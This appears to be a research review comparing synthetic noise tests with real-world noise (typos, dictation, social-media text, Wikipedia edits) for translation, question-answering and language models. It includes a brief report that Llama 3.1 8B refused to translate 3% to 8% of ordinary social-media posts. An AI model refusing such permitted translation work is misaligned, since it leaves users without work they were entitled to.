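Later systems cope with typos far better. In *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, Peters and Martins (2024) compared four generations of translation technology. The OPUS models are small, and each translates between one pair of languages. NLLB covers 202 languages, Tower is a language model of 7 billion parameters adapted for translation, and GPT-3.5 is the general-purpose model behind early versions of ChatGPT. They scored the translations with COMET, a program trained to agree with human judgments of quality, because it compares meaning rather than relying on matching words.

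On clean sentences translated from English into French, OPUS, NLLB, Tower and GPT-3.5 all scored between 87.74 and 88.83. Peters and Martins then swapped letters in 10% to 100% of the words and fitted a line to each system's drop in score. Based on these lines, OPUS would lose 71 points if every word had a swap, NLLB 22, Tower 19 and GPT-3.5 only 4. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, because an older multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters lost almost as many points as OPUS, while an NLLB model of similar size did not.

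They also ran the systems on MTNT, a set of Reddit comments. In English-to-French translation, the four systems ranked in the same order on MTNT as on the swap test, with GPT-3.5 best and OPUS worst. But they also ranked in that order on clean text, so general skill could explain the agreement, just as it could for image classifiers. In French-to-English translation, NLLB was ahead of Tower on the swap test but two points behind it on the Reddit comments.

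A better comparison comes from MultiLexNorm, a set of social-media posts, mostly tweets, each paired with a version that a person had cleaned up. Peters and Martins had each system translate both versions and measured how much worse the translation of the original post was. Comparing each system with itself removes most of the effect of general translation skill.

The cleaned versions change 6.9% of the words in the English posts and 8.9% in the German ones. Multiplying each system's loss at full noise in the swap test by these shares gives the expected losses below.

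| System | English to German, expected | English to German, measured | German to English, expected | German to English, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS | 5.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 |
| NLLB | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Tower | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.3 |

The forecast is rough, since the measured losses come from a related scoring program that works without a human translation. Even so, the swap test predicts the losses fairly well. It correctly identifies OPUS as the most fragile system and GPT-3.5 as the most robust in both directions, and most of its predicted losses are about the right size. However, it gets the order of NLLB and Tower wrong for translation from German, and it underestimates GPT-3.5's loss by a factor of three or four. A likely reason is that a strong model can easily correct swapped letters but can't handle a tweet's abbreviations and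 slang without having learned what they mean. If so, typo tests underestimate losses most for the best systems.

Correcting the text before translation helped greatly with artificial typos but lowered scores on real comments. When at least half the words had artificial errors, a large correction model raised OPUS's score by more than 40 COMET points. On the real comments in MTNT, the same model lowered the scores of all four systems by more than a point. With Tower, it improved the translations of 29% of the sentences and made 35% worse. Belinkov and Bisk had earlier found a milder version of this problem with Google Translate. Google's spell-checker raised the score on misspelled French from 16.7 to 21.4, far below the 43.3 for clean text, and made translations of misspelled Czech slightly worse.

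### When testers disagree about the right translation

The correct translation of a sentence with an artificial typo is simply the translation of the clean sentence, but real messages often have no obvious correct translation. *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard* (Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden, 2025) compares the translation instructions for four collections of translated social-media text. All four required translators to correct spelling and grammar, but they differed on stretched words, capitals used for emphasis, abbreviations and hashtags. The two that differed most agreed on only five of twelve such points.

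These choices can affect scores more than the differences between systems do. On one collection of French posts, Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter model from Google, gained up to 9 COMET points when its prompt included guidelines for handling such features. Most of the gain came from keeping the usernames at the start of posts, which the model had been leaving out. By comparison, OPUS and GPT-3.5 differ by less than 5 points in either direction on MTNT. Nishimwe and colleagues also found that the program used for the MultiLexNorm measurements handles translations in very non-standard language poorly, so a system that kept a tweet's slang may have lost points for it.

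Some failures on real posts would never show up in a typo test. Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate 3% of the posts in one collection, and up to 8% when the prompt included instructions such as keeping the profanity. Gemma 2 translated the French "stoplé", a phonetic spelling of "s'il te plaît" (please), as "stopped", and such instructions did not fix the error. Belinkov and Bisk often found phonetic misspellings in German, and letter swaps don't imitate them.

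The most recent models still have trouble with social-media text, mostly for reasons other than spelling. *CULTURE-CMT* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 configurations of current models on translating 572 Chinese comments into English. In one comment, a tennis fan complains that "Ziwei" has no fighting spirit. Ziwei is a character in a well-known television drama, but under a post about the Rome Masters it is a nickname for the player Alexander Zverev. Swapping letters in test sentences would not reproduce this problem, and a spell-checker would not fix it.

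When shown the original post and run without extended reasoning, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra each failed to convey the meaning or tone of 22.9% of the comments. Without the post, their failure rates were 27.8% and 28.7%. These rates don't apply to ordinary comments, because Wu and colleagues selected the hard ones from a set of 40,000. The translations were judged by a model that agreed with people 77% of the time on whether a translation was acceptable, so small differences between systems may not be meaningful. A mid-sized model that Wu and colleagues trained on 1.2 million examples of social-media translation had the lowest failure rate, about 18%.

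## Do noise tests predict failures on questions people type or speak?

When someone uses a search engine or an assistant, the noise is usually in the request. Requests are short, so one misheard name can remove the only word that identifies the subject. Researchers can easily re-create noisy requests by asking people to retype clean benchmark questions or read them aloud. *NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) did this with 1,190 questions from SQuAD, a benchmark in which systems find answers in Wikipedia passages. It also used programs to imitate the same kinds of noise, so each system was tested on both the human-made and the program-made version of every question.

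For typing, a program replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard in about a quarter of the words. In the human version, three people retyped the questions without seeing their own text, so they could not correct slips. For speech, a synthetic voice read the questions to Google's speech recogniser, and in the human version three people read them to the same recogniser. For translation, a program translated each question into German and back, while the human version used Google Translate to put German questions from professional translators into English. None of the people involved in the human versions was asking a question of their own.

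The table shows how many F1 points each system lost. F1 measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how much the words in an answer overlap with those in the correct answer. All four systems are much older than today's chatbots.

| System | Clean score | Typing, program | Typing, people | Speech, program | Speech, people | Translation, program | Translation, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 14.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 14.3 | 4.0 | 5.1 |
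| BiDAF-ELMo | 75.4 | 11.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 | 12.9 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 7.6 | 17.5 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 7.5 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Average | 79.1 | 11.1 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 13.9 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Every system lost accuracy in every condition, as the existence claim predicts. The program overstated the typing loss more than fourfold and reproduced less than half of the speech loss. A developer who had only the artificial versions would have worked on typing first, although human speech reduced accuracy nearly six times as much as human typing.

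Much of the mismatch for typing comes from the noise rate. The program got 24% of the words wrong and the typists 7%. If the loss grows in proportion to the share of wrong words, the program's result implies a loss of 3.4 points at the typists' rate, not far from the measured 2.4. The same correction is not enough for speech. The recogniser got 17% of the words wrong with the synthetic voice and 31% with the human ones. Adjusting for that difference would raise the expected loss to 9.8 points, still four points below the measured loss.

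Ravichander and colleagues looked at 50 questions that BERT could answer in their original form but not after a person had spoken them and a speech recogniser had transcribed them. In 28% the transcript was meaningless, in 12% the recogniser had made something up, and in 10% it had lost a name. Only 4% came from words that sound alike, the kind of error Zhu and colleagues used to imitate speech. In another 14%, the transcript differed from the original question only in punctuation, which speech recognisers tend to omit. Removing the punctuation from the clean questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, so a developer can test for that part of the problem without recording anyone.

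### Choosing and repairing a system

The four systems rank in the same order by score in all six noisy conditions, and Ravichander and colleagues conclude that synthetic noise can stand in for natural noise when choosing a model. However, the clean scores already give almost the same order, except that BERT and RoBERTa, a quarter of a point apart, are reversed. The drop in score from clean to noisy questions is better evidence. RoBERTa loses least in every condition, and for speech, synthetic and natural noise rank all four systems identically by loss. For typing and translation, the order of the other three changes. Four systems is a small sample, but the synthetic tests did identify the system that loses least under natural noise, which the clean scores did not.

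The choice of speech recogniser mattered as much as whether the voice was human. On the human recordings, BERT scored 43.6 with Kaldi, an open-source recogniser, and 67.1 with Google's. The effect of translation depended heavily on the source language. BERT lost 4.7 points when the questions were translated from German and 13.7 when they were translated from Thai, so a test that translates questions into German and back is a poor guide to how well a system will work for Thai users.

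Ravichander and colleagues also retrained BERT on questions with computer-generated noise. Training on simulated speech raised its score on the human recordings from 67.1 to 75.9, recovering half of the loss. Simulated speech also worked best for the retyped questions, but it recovered only 0.6 of the 2.8 points lost. Simulated typos helped less, which suggests that neighbouring-key errors poorly match the errors typists make.

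### What people get wrong when they type

A small count of users' own errors supports this. Ravichander and colleagues found 124 errors in 150 questions posted on Yahoo! Answers, excluding deliberate spellings such as "thanx". Of these, 55 involved apostrophes, and others were misplaced spaces or spellings the writer probably believed were right, such as "warrenty". Only 31 looked like typing slips, and only one of those came from hitting a neighbouring key, which is the only error their typing program makes. The retyped questions also lack most of the errors in this count, because the typists had the correct spelling in front of them.

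*Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) tested search systems that find passages by comparing numerical representations of the query and the text. It used a program to generate misspelled questions because no large collection of real ones existed. The program made random letter edits, neighbouring-key errors and substitutions from a dictionary of common misspellings. The same program produced the typos for training and testing, so a good result might show only that the system had learned to handle that program's typos.

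Zhuang and Zuccon's DL-Typo (2022) is a set of real misspelled queries, so results on it do not depend on a typo generator. *Typo-Robust Representation Learning for Dense Retrieval* (2023) scored several training methods on both DL-Typo and generated typos, using the misspelled and correct forms of each query. Comparing the results can show whether training on generated typos also helps with misspellings that people made. The comparison is less suited to measuring which kind of typo reduces performance more, because the two sets contain different queries.

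### Typing and dictating in Chinese

Swapping letters makes little sense in Chinese, where people usually type the sound of a word in Roman letters and pick the characters from a list that the software offers. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore collected noise from people typing and speaking. Three typists, each using different software, re-entered every test sentence. Ten speakers from different parts of China were asked to keep their accents as they read the sentences into their phones, and a commercial speech recogniser transcribed the recordings.

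Automatic noise in Chinese usually replaces single characters with others that sound the same. Two judges compared this noise with errors from typing and dictation in 160 pairs of sentences. They found the typed version more plausible than the automatic one 87.5% of the time, and the dictated version more plausible 86.3% of the time. One reason is that the program changes one character inside a word, whereas a typist who picks wrongly from the list of suggested words gets the whole word wrong. Typists picked the wrong word in 56% of their errors and mistyped the sound in the other 44%.

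Si and colleagues told typists to keep up a pace of about 40 characters a minute and forbade corrections, and 17% to 19% of the characters they typed were wrong. People who can see and fix their mistakes presumably send cleaner text, so the losses from typed noise are probably larger than in real use. On questions about a passage, a Chinese version of RoBERTa fell from 69.8% correct to 60.8% with typed noise and 56.0% with dictated noise. Results also varied with the typist, since the model averaged 60.8% across the three typists but answered only 46.7% of the questions correctly in all three typists' versions.

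In a second task, the model had to decide whether two customer-service questions meant the same thing. Typing noise cut its accuracy on matching pairs from 78.9% to 42.8% but raised its accuracy on non-matching pairs from 65.8% to 81.9%. Si and colleagues explain that the model treats shared words as a sign of shared meaning, and typing errors reduce the number of shared words. A tester who looked only at matching pairs would see a large drop in accuracy and miss that the model had mostly shifted towards answering "different".

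*READIN*'s main results give no model scores on the automatic typos, so they cannot show whether those typos would have predicted the size of the losses. Si and colleagues did train the model on extra examples with program-made character swaps to see whether this would reduce the losses. Its accuracy on matching pairs with typing noise rose to 48.3%, but on the other pairs it fell to 76.6%, so the average barely changed, from 62.3% to 62.4%. On the passage questions, the training lowered the score on typed noise from 60.8% to 53.0% and the clean score by ten points.

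### Amazon's six kinds of noise

A task-oriented assistant works out what the user wants, such as to book a flight, then picks out details such as the city. Krone, Sengupta and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Goal Oriented Dialogue Systems to Real-World Noise*, tested BERT on both steps with six kinds of noise that Amazon's researchers describe as common in conversations between people and bots. The test sentences were altered benchmark requests, not sentences from those conversations. Trained staff reworded requests to produce four of the kinds, a rule put every request into capitals, and a program inserted misspellings from a public list of human errors into 15% of the words.

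The table gives the share of requests for which BERT identified the right intention, before and after the change. ATIS contains questions about flights, and Snips contains commands to a general assistant.

| Noise | Source | ATIS | Snips |
|---|---|---|---|
| All capitals | Rule | 98.8 → 73.1 | 99.0 → 23.3 |
| Misspellings | Program, from human errors | 98.8 → 97.3 | 99.0 → 98.7 |
| Abbreviations | Staff | 96.0 → 86.5 | 97.9 → 96.9 |
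| Changed word forms | Staff | 98.0 → 97.1 | 98.0 → 96.9 |
| Synonyms | Staff | 96.9 → 57.6 | 98.8 → 98.3 |
| Paraphrases | Staff | 97.1 → 90.9 | 98.8 → 98.5 |

Krone and colleagues report an average loss of 13.5 points. Three of the twelve results, the two for capitals and the one for synonyms in flight requests, account for 87% of the total loss, and the other nine average 2.4 points. The overall average therefore depends on giving every kind of noise equal weight. An operator would need to know how many users type in capitals, and cannot learn that from a benchmark written by staff.

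The synonym result also comes from the way ATIS defines its categories. BERT had learned to associate "flight" with questions about flights and "plane" with questions about aircraft, so replacing one word with the other changed its answer. A user who says "plane" might well meet the same failure, but this test did not measure how often people use that word when asking for flights.

The results for repair are more encouraging than *READIN*'s. Training on program-generated synonyms raised BERT's accuracy on flight requests with staff-written synonyms from 57.6% to 90.4%. Misspellings mostly hurt the second step, picking out details, and lowered its score on flight requests from 95.6 to 87.0. Training on artificial misspellings brought the score back to 94.3, even though the test used people's own misspellings. Training on automatic paraphrases did not help with staff-written paraphrases of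 flight requests.

### Making typos more realistic

Recent work on large language models mostly imitates human typing instead of collecting it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces MulTypo, a program that generates typos based on the keyboard layouts of twelve languages. It simulates hitting neighbouring keys, swaps two letters only if different hands would type them, favours long words and never changes a word's first letter. People judged its output more natural than random typos in eleven of the languages. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 of 15 sentences, against 4.8 for random typos.

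Zhao and colleagues also inserted misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history into the same test questions and gave all three versions to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The table shows some of its scores, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi.

| Task | Typos per 100 words | Random typos | Modelled typos | Wikipedia misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 10 | 74.8 | 76.6 | 73.1 |
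| Reading comprehension | 70 | 56.2 | 61.9 | 52.7 |
| School mathematics | 10 | 46.9 | 53.8 | 53.3 |
| School mathematics | 40 | 26.0 | 42.7 | 36.2 |
| School mathematics | 70 | 12.0 | 38.8 | 16.4 |
| Translation | 70 | 24.2 | 29.7 | 22.5 |

Across Zhao and colleagues' fifteen combinations of task and noise rate, the modelled typos did the least harm in twelve, although the researchers describe them as generally falling between random typos and Wikipedia misspellings. In eleven of the fifteen, random typos came closer than modelled typos to the effect of the Wikipedia misspellings. Typos that look natural to a reader evidently don't always affect a model the way the Wikipedia misspellings do.

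The Wikipedia set is an imperfect standard, however. It includes edits that replaced a word with one of different meaning, so some of the harm has nothing to do with spelling. As in the translation tests, a program also decided where the errors went and how many there were. MulTypo leaves numbers alone, which could partly explain why it did less harm in mathematics if the other two methods altered them. At 10 typos per 100 words, the most realistic of the three rates, MulTypo almost matched the Wikipedia misspellings on mathematics. On a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, however, random typos came closer to the Wikipedia result than MulTypo did (37.8 for Wikipedia misspellings, 35.7 for random typos and 43.4 for MulTypo).

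Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025), in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*, applied the same Wikipedia collection to mathematics problems and compared its effect with that of random punctuation marks. The table gives the average accuracy of six open models over four sets of problems, and the loss from the clean score, in points and as a share of that score. The punctuation column shows results for the heaviest of the three levels they tried.

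| Model | Clean | Lost to punctuation | Lost to misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 77.1 | 4.6 (6.0%) | 12.0 (15.6%) |
| Mistral 7B | 39.5 | 5.5 (13.9%) | 5.6 (14.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.2 | 2.7 (5.1%) | 7.4 (13.9%) |
| Qwen3 4B | 78.6 | 3.8 (4.8%) | 10.7 (13.6%) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 84.1 | 2.3 (2.7%) | 7.0 (8.3%) |
| Qwen3 14B | 80.0 | 2.3 (2.9%) | 6.0 (7.5%) |

Even heavy punctuation lowered the models' scores by only 3.6 points on average, while the misspellings lowered them by 8.2. Whether the punctuation test correctly ranks the models by how much misspellings hurt them depends on the measure. In points, Mistral 7B loses the most to punctuation and the least to misspellings. As a share of the clean score, the two rankings differ only by swaps between neighbouring models. The two largest models lose the smallest share in both, so general skill may account for much of the agreement.

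The misspelled questions are often worse than anything a user would send. One problem about a woman who keeps ducks contains the line "The eats three por breakfast every morning Rand bakes muffins por heir friends". Each substitution comes from an edit someone made on Wikipedia, but the program applied them to nearly every word it could. "She" has become "The", so the reader no longer knows who eats the eggs, and the model output that Alavi and colleagues quote has the ducks eating them. Because that mistake is understandable, the 8.2 points are a doubtful estimate of how much ordinary misspellings hurt performance.

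Voting over repeated answers did not reduce the loss from either kind of noise. Alavi and colleagues had each model answer every question several times and took the most common answer. With five answers instead of one, average accuracy on clean questions rose from 68.8% to 76.0%, but the loss to misspellings grew from 8.2 to 8.6 points and the loss to heavy punctuation from 3.6 to 4.2. They say voting largely neutralised the punctuation loss, but that is true only in the sense that the higher starting accuracy makes up for it.

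### Typing compared with talking

People now commonly dictate instructions to assistants and coding tools. *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (Hu, Segura and colleagues, 2026) compared typing and speech on five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. The study simulated both kinds of input. Rules produced the typing errors, and a small language model rewrote benchmark questions as someone might say them, or as a dictation tool might tidy them up.

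In Hu and colleagues' tests, typing errors lowered accuracy by an average of 3.0% across six benchmarks, and spoken versions of the questions lowered it by 9.7%. Speech also caused the larger drop for the people in *NoiseQA*, but largely because a speech recogniser garbled their words. Hu and colleagues' spoken questions contain no recognition errors. They left out a version in which a synthetic voice speaks to a recogniser, because such a voice is too clear to produce realistic mistakes. *NoiseQA* supports that decision, since its recogniser got 17% of words wrong with synthetic voices and 31% with human ones. Hu and colleagues' results show that models do worse when a question has the loose structure of speech. Replacing words with similar-sounding ones lowered accuracy by only 0.4%, and deleting every "um" from the spoken versions recovered none of the lost accuracy.

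Rewriting the spoken question in concise textbook form did the most harm, lowering performance by 24.1%. Some of these rewrites changed the question's meaning. When Hu and colleagues kept only the items that a judging model considered equivalent to the original, the loss fell to 14.9%. A dictation tool that shortened its users' requests could cause failures with or without changing their meaning, and the difference would matter little to the user.

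In their typing tests, across two models and three benchmarks, accuracy hardly moved until about 12% of the words contained an error, and then it fell quickly, which helps explain why the noise rate matters so much. The retyped questions in *NoiseQA* had errors in 7% of their words, so a test that damages a quarter of the words or more may measure a steep drop in accuracy that ordinary typists seldom cause. The choice of wrong letter mattered much less. Hitting a neighbouring key lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, and typing a random letter lowered it by 3.6.

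When Hu and colleagues ran Qwen3 8B on 164 school mathematics problems, letting it reason before answering removed most of the loss from typing errors but little of the loss from speech-style wording. The loss from random wrong letters fell from 7.3 points to nothing measurable, and the loss from neighbouring-key errors fell from 6.8 to 1.8. The loss on conversational questions fell only from 6.4 to 5.5, and the loss on compressed questions grew from 27.0 to 33.5. One model on 164 problems is thin evidence, and Hu and colleagues warn against treating these figures as estimates for a frontier assistant. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about some typo results for stronger models. For example, Romanou and colleagues measured GPT-5's loss to typos with minimal reasoning, and users who let it reason may lose much less.

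## Do artificial edits act like the changes real writers make?

Typing slips and garbled speech are accidents, but people also change text deliberately. An editor rewrites a paragraph to improve it, or a commenter disguises a word to get past a filter. A natural perturbation is a change that a person made for their own reasons. Such changes reach working systems all the time, because a program that answers questions from Wikipedia uses the latest version of an article, and a moderation system processes whatever commenters post. Researchers have compared both kinds of deliberate change with the artificial edits that testers use.

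### From Wikipedia's edit history to a test

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, used a five-step procedure to turn Wikipedia edits into a perturbation test. They started from benchmarks built on Wikipedia passages, such as SQuAD 1.1. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer, which a good system should decline.

1. Collect the full revision history of every article behind the benchmark and compare each version with the one before it.
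2. Where an editor modified a paragraph, keep the earlier and later versions as a pair, provided both are longer than 500 characters.
3. Search the pairs for earlier versions that match a benchmark passage word for word. If a passage turns up in several pairs, pick one at random.
4. Keep a pair only if, for at least one question, all the accepted answers still appear in the later version.
5. Ask each system the same questions twice, once with the original passage and once with the edited one.

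The questions and correct answers stay the same, as in any perturbation test, but the edits come from people. The fourth step limits the test to edits that leave the answer in the text. Edits that delete the answer or change the fact could also cause failures in use, but the test cannot count those failures.

One passage lists business leaders who attended the University of Chicago, and the question asks which of them was chief executive of Goldman Sachs (Jon Corzine). An editor later added nine names to the list, including two former chief operating officers of the bank. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B both answered correctly from the original passage, but both named one of the added people when given the edited version. Although the editor only wanted a fuller list, the addition had much the same effect as the distracting sentences that testers insert on purpose.

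### Ordinary edits and selected edits

Ordinary edits did little harm to the sixteen encoder-only models that Wu and colleagues tested. On SQuAD 1.1, each model lost between 0.21% and 1.0% of its original F1 score. On SQuAD 2.0, the largest loss was 1.52% overall and 3.06% on the questions that have an answer. Ten models did slightly better on the unanswerable questions after the edits, which offset part of the loss in their overall scores.

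The same paper also reports that language models' performance fell by between 4.4% and 28.28% on two smaller sets, which Wu and colleagues built by searching for failures. For each pair of passages, they counted how many encoder-only models answered correctly from the earlier version and wrongly from the later one, then counted the failures in the opposite direction. They kept whichever direction produced more failures, so in some pairs the "edited" passage is the older one. They also dropped every question on which no model had failed, which left 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0.

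A set built this way would show a loss for the encoder-only models even if edits made passages no harder on average. Any rewording turns some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and this search keeps mainly the first kind. The search did not use language models, so their losses do show that different kinds of model tend to fail on the same questions. But the size of those losses does not estimate how much accuracy an operator should expect to lose when Wikipedia changes.

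*Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025), an earlier version of the study, reports results for some of the same models on the full sets. The table compares the change in each model's score on the full sets with the change on the selected questions.

| Model | SQuAD 1.1, all | SQuAD 1.1, selected | SQuAD 2.0, all | SQuAD 2.0, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 XL | −0.98% | −11.05% | −1.37% | −12.79% |
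| Gemma 2 9B | −0.89% | −8.62% | −0.92% | −7.67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.38% | −15.61% | +0.39% | −9.59% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.96% | −12.11% | −0.37% | −10.29% |
| Mistral 7B | +0.39% | −13.20% | −1.28% | −6.58% |
| Falcon 7B | −0.88% | −6.40% | −5.38% | −28.28% |

Most losses on the full sets are about 1% or less, though Falcon 7B is the exception on SQuAD 2.0. Its 28.28% loss on the selected questions looks large partly because it is measured relative to a low starting score. The score fell from 32.81 to 23.53, about 9 points. GPT-4o, the strongest model on the selected SQuAD 1.1 questions, fell from 93.16 to 85.90, about 7 points.

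Wu and colleagues edited four other benchmarks without searching for failures, and the results give a better idea of what happens on harder questions. On BoolQ, a yes-or-no question set, the scores of all eleven language models fell by between 3.05% and 5.25%. On the other three, changes ranged from a gain of 3.17% to a loss of 9.98%, with the largest loss in the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B.

The language models may also have seen SQuAD's original passages and answers during training, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. That would raise the models' scores on the originals and make an edit look more harmful than it is. The same team studied passages that had changed by different amounts in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025). Models' accuracy fell as the passages differed more from their original wording, but people's accuracy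 showed no consistent decline. The effect on models was stronger for questions that depend on matching the passage's wording than for questions that need more reasoning.

### Can people still answer?

A failure counts against a model only if a person could still answer correctly from the edited text. Wu and colleagues checked this for 210 edited SQuAD 2.0 passages where the edits had changed at least one encoder-only model's answer from right to wrong. Two people answered the questions using only the edited passages, and a third settled their disagreements. They answered 86% correctly. Of the 29 questions they got wrong, 26 were unanswerable, and people may get such questions wrong even with the original passage.

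The artificial edits did worse on this check. Wu and colleagues applied sixteen methods to SQuAD passages and, for each method, drew 50 questions that GPT-3.5 had failed after the edit. The table shows how many of these questions people could answer correctly for eight of the methods.

| Artificial edit | Answered correctly by people |
|---|---|
| Words split in two | 74% |
| Random letters inserted | 70% |
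| A run of words removed | 68% |
| Synonyms | 62% |
| Letter swaps inside words | 60% |
| Whole passage paraphrased | 48% |
| Passage rewritten in another style | 46% |
| Distracting sentence added | 28% |

People answered 57% of the questions correctly on average across all sixteen methods, so a tester who blames the model for every wrong answer after an artificial edit would be mistaken in a large share of cases. The percentages for single methods are uncertain by about 13 points either way because each is based on 50 questions.

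The comparison with real edits is also not quite even, because the failures on real edits came from sixteen older models and those on artificial edits came from GPT-3.5. A stronger model gets most of the readable questions right, so a larger share of its remaining failures will be questions that people can't answer either. The difference in models, rather than in edits, may explain some of the gap between 86% and 57%.

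Low validity also doesn't explain all the large drops in score. Wu and colleagues doubt the steep drops caused by distracting sentences, split words and inserted words because people often failed on those items too. That explanation fits the distracting sentences, but people did better on split words than on any other artificial edit. Splitting words cut DistilBERT's score on SQuAD 1.1 by 28.25%, while GPT-3.5's rose by 0.17%. The damage from splitting words seems to depend on how a model processes words, not on whether the text still makes sense.

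### Where the edit falls

Wu and colleagues looked for the real edits that cause failures by comparing passages on which a model had gone wrong with passages on which every encoder-only model stayed right. People sorted the edits by purpose, such as copy-editing, adding material, updating facts or vandalism. Both groups of passages had about the same mix of edit types. Copy-editing, which is meant to improve a text, contributed to more than 40% of the failures, and some vandalism helped models to answer correctly. The size of an edit in bytes had almost no correlation with failure.

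The position of the edit mattered much more. Among answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unedited in 71.5% of the successes and 34.5% of the failures. Zhu and colleagues found a similar pattern in mathematics problems, where a letter swap did far more harm inside a number than elsewhere.

Real editors often leave the sentence containing the answer unchanged, which is a problem for tests that spread noise evenly. Wu and colleagues set their artificial character and word edits to a rate of 30%. A program that changed 30% of words at random would leave a twenty-word sentence untouched less than once in a thousand times, so it would almost always alter the answer sentence. This partly explains why, on SQuAD 1.1, letter swaps lowered the performance of the sixteen encoder-only models by an average of 5.3%, while real edits lowered it by 0.5%. A test could match real edits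 more closely by choosing sentences as editors do, but the noise rate alone is not enough to identify those sentences.

### Would a letter-swap test pick the right model?

Wu and colleagues publish each model's losses on SQuAD 1.1 under both kinds of edit, but no correlation between the two sets of losses. The ranks and correlations below were calculated for this report. Rank 1 is the model that lost most.

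| Model | Loss to real edits | Rank | Loss to letter swaps | Rank | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT base v1 | 1.00% | 1 | 7.59% | 2 | 1 |
| BERT base uncased | 0.87% | 2 | 7.30% | 3 | 1 |
| ALBERT large v2 | 0.80% | 3 | 5.81% | 8 | 25 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v1 | 0.75% | 4 | 2.82% | 15 | 121 |
| BERT large cased | 0.63% | 5 | 3.96% | 12 | 49 |
| RoBERTa base | 0.61% | 6 | 4.19% | 11 | 25 |
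| DistilBERT | 0.60% | 7 | 8.18% | 1 | 36 |
| DeBERTa large | 0.52% | 8 | 1.78% | 16 | 64 |
| SpanBERT large | 0.51% | 9 | 5.54% | 9 | 0 |
| ALBERT xxlarge v2 | 0.46% | 10 | 2.98% | 13 | 9 |
| ALBERT large v1 | 0.42% | 11 | 6.27% | 6 | 25 |
| BERT large uncased | 0.35% | 12 | 5.06% | 10 | 4 |
| ALBERT base v2 | 0.34% | 13 | 6.79% | 5 | 64 |
| RoBERTa large | 0.29% | 14 | 2.83% | 14 | 0 |
| SpanBERT base | 0.26% | 15 | 7.06% | 4 | 121 |
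| BERT base cased | 0.21% | 16 | 6.04% | 7 | 81 |

Spearman's correlation measures how well two rankings agree, on the same scale from −1 to 1 as Pearson's. With $n$ models and a difference $d$ between each model's two ranks,

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 626}{16 \times 255} \approx 0.08.$$

The models' rankings on letter swaps and on real edits are almost unrelated. DeBERTa large withstood letter swaps best but came in the middle on real edits, while BERT base cased did best on real edits and only about average on swaps. Paraphrasing the whole passage looks more like copy-editing, but ranking the models by their losses to paraphrase agrees no better with their ranking on real edits (−0.06).

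This is weak evidence that no link exists. Every loss to real edits in the table is 1% or less, so chance could easily reorder the models. On a thousand questions, the largest and smallest losses would differ by about seven answers. The 95% interval for a correlation of 0.08 among sixteen models runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.55, and the real uncertainty is greater because six of the sixteen are versions of ALBERT.

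A second calculation uses SQuAD 2.0's answerable questions, where real edits lowered scores more, by 1.42% to 3.06%. Losses from real edits on these questions have a correlation of −0.45 with losses from letter swaps. The two xxlarge versions of ALBERT were among the three models least hurt by swaps but lost the most to real edits. The interval for the correlation still just includes zero, and a model that declines to answer more often after an edit loses on these questions while gaining on the unanswerable ones. The negative correlation is therefore not good evidence that the swap test ranks models backwards, but neither calculation gives a buyer reason to trust the test's ranking.

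### Training on artificial noise

Training on artificial edits might still make a model more robust, even if those edits rank models badly. Wu and colleagues first retrained six encoder-only models with real edits, adding 5,262 edited passages and their 22,033 questions to SQuAD 1.1's training data. The table gives F1 scores for three of the models on the selected SQuAD 1.1 questions, before and after retraining.

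| Model | Original passages | Edited passages | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 70.5 → 63.4 | 47.6 → 51.9 | 32.4% → 18.2% |
| DeBERTa large | 92.5 → 91.8 | 78.5 → 81.5 | 15.2% → 11.2% |
| RoBERTa large | 90.2 → 87.2 | 79.5 → 76.5 | 11.9% → 12.2% |

DistilBERT's performance drop nearly halved, but mostly because it did worse on the original passages. DeBERTa large made a more useful gain, and RoBERTa large did worse on both kinds of passage.

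Wu and colleagues then retrained the models on thirteen kinds of artificial letter- and word-level noise. This also helped with real edits, sometimes more than training on real edits had. DistilBERT, the weakest model, benefited most. In contrast, Belinkov and Bisk's translation systems gained almost nothing on real misspellings from training on artificial noise.

Both sets of gains are probably too large, because the test questions were chosen partly because these models had failed on them. A model retrained on clean text from a different random starting point would also get some of these questions right from the edited passage and miss others that the original model had answered correctly from the unedited one. The gap would therefore shrink even if the model had learned nothing about edits. A fair comparison needs such a model as a control, but Wu and colleagues compare the retrained models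 only with the original models.

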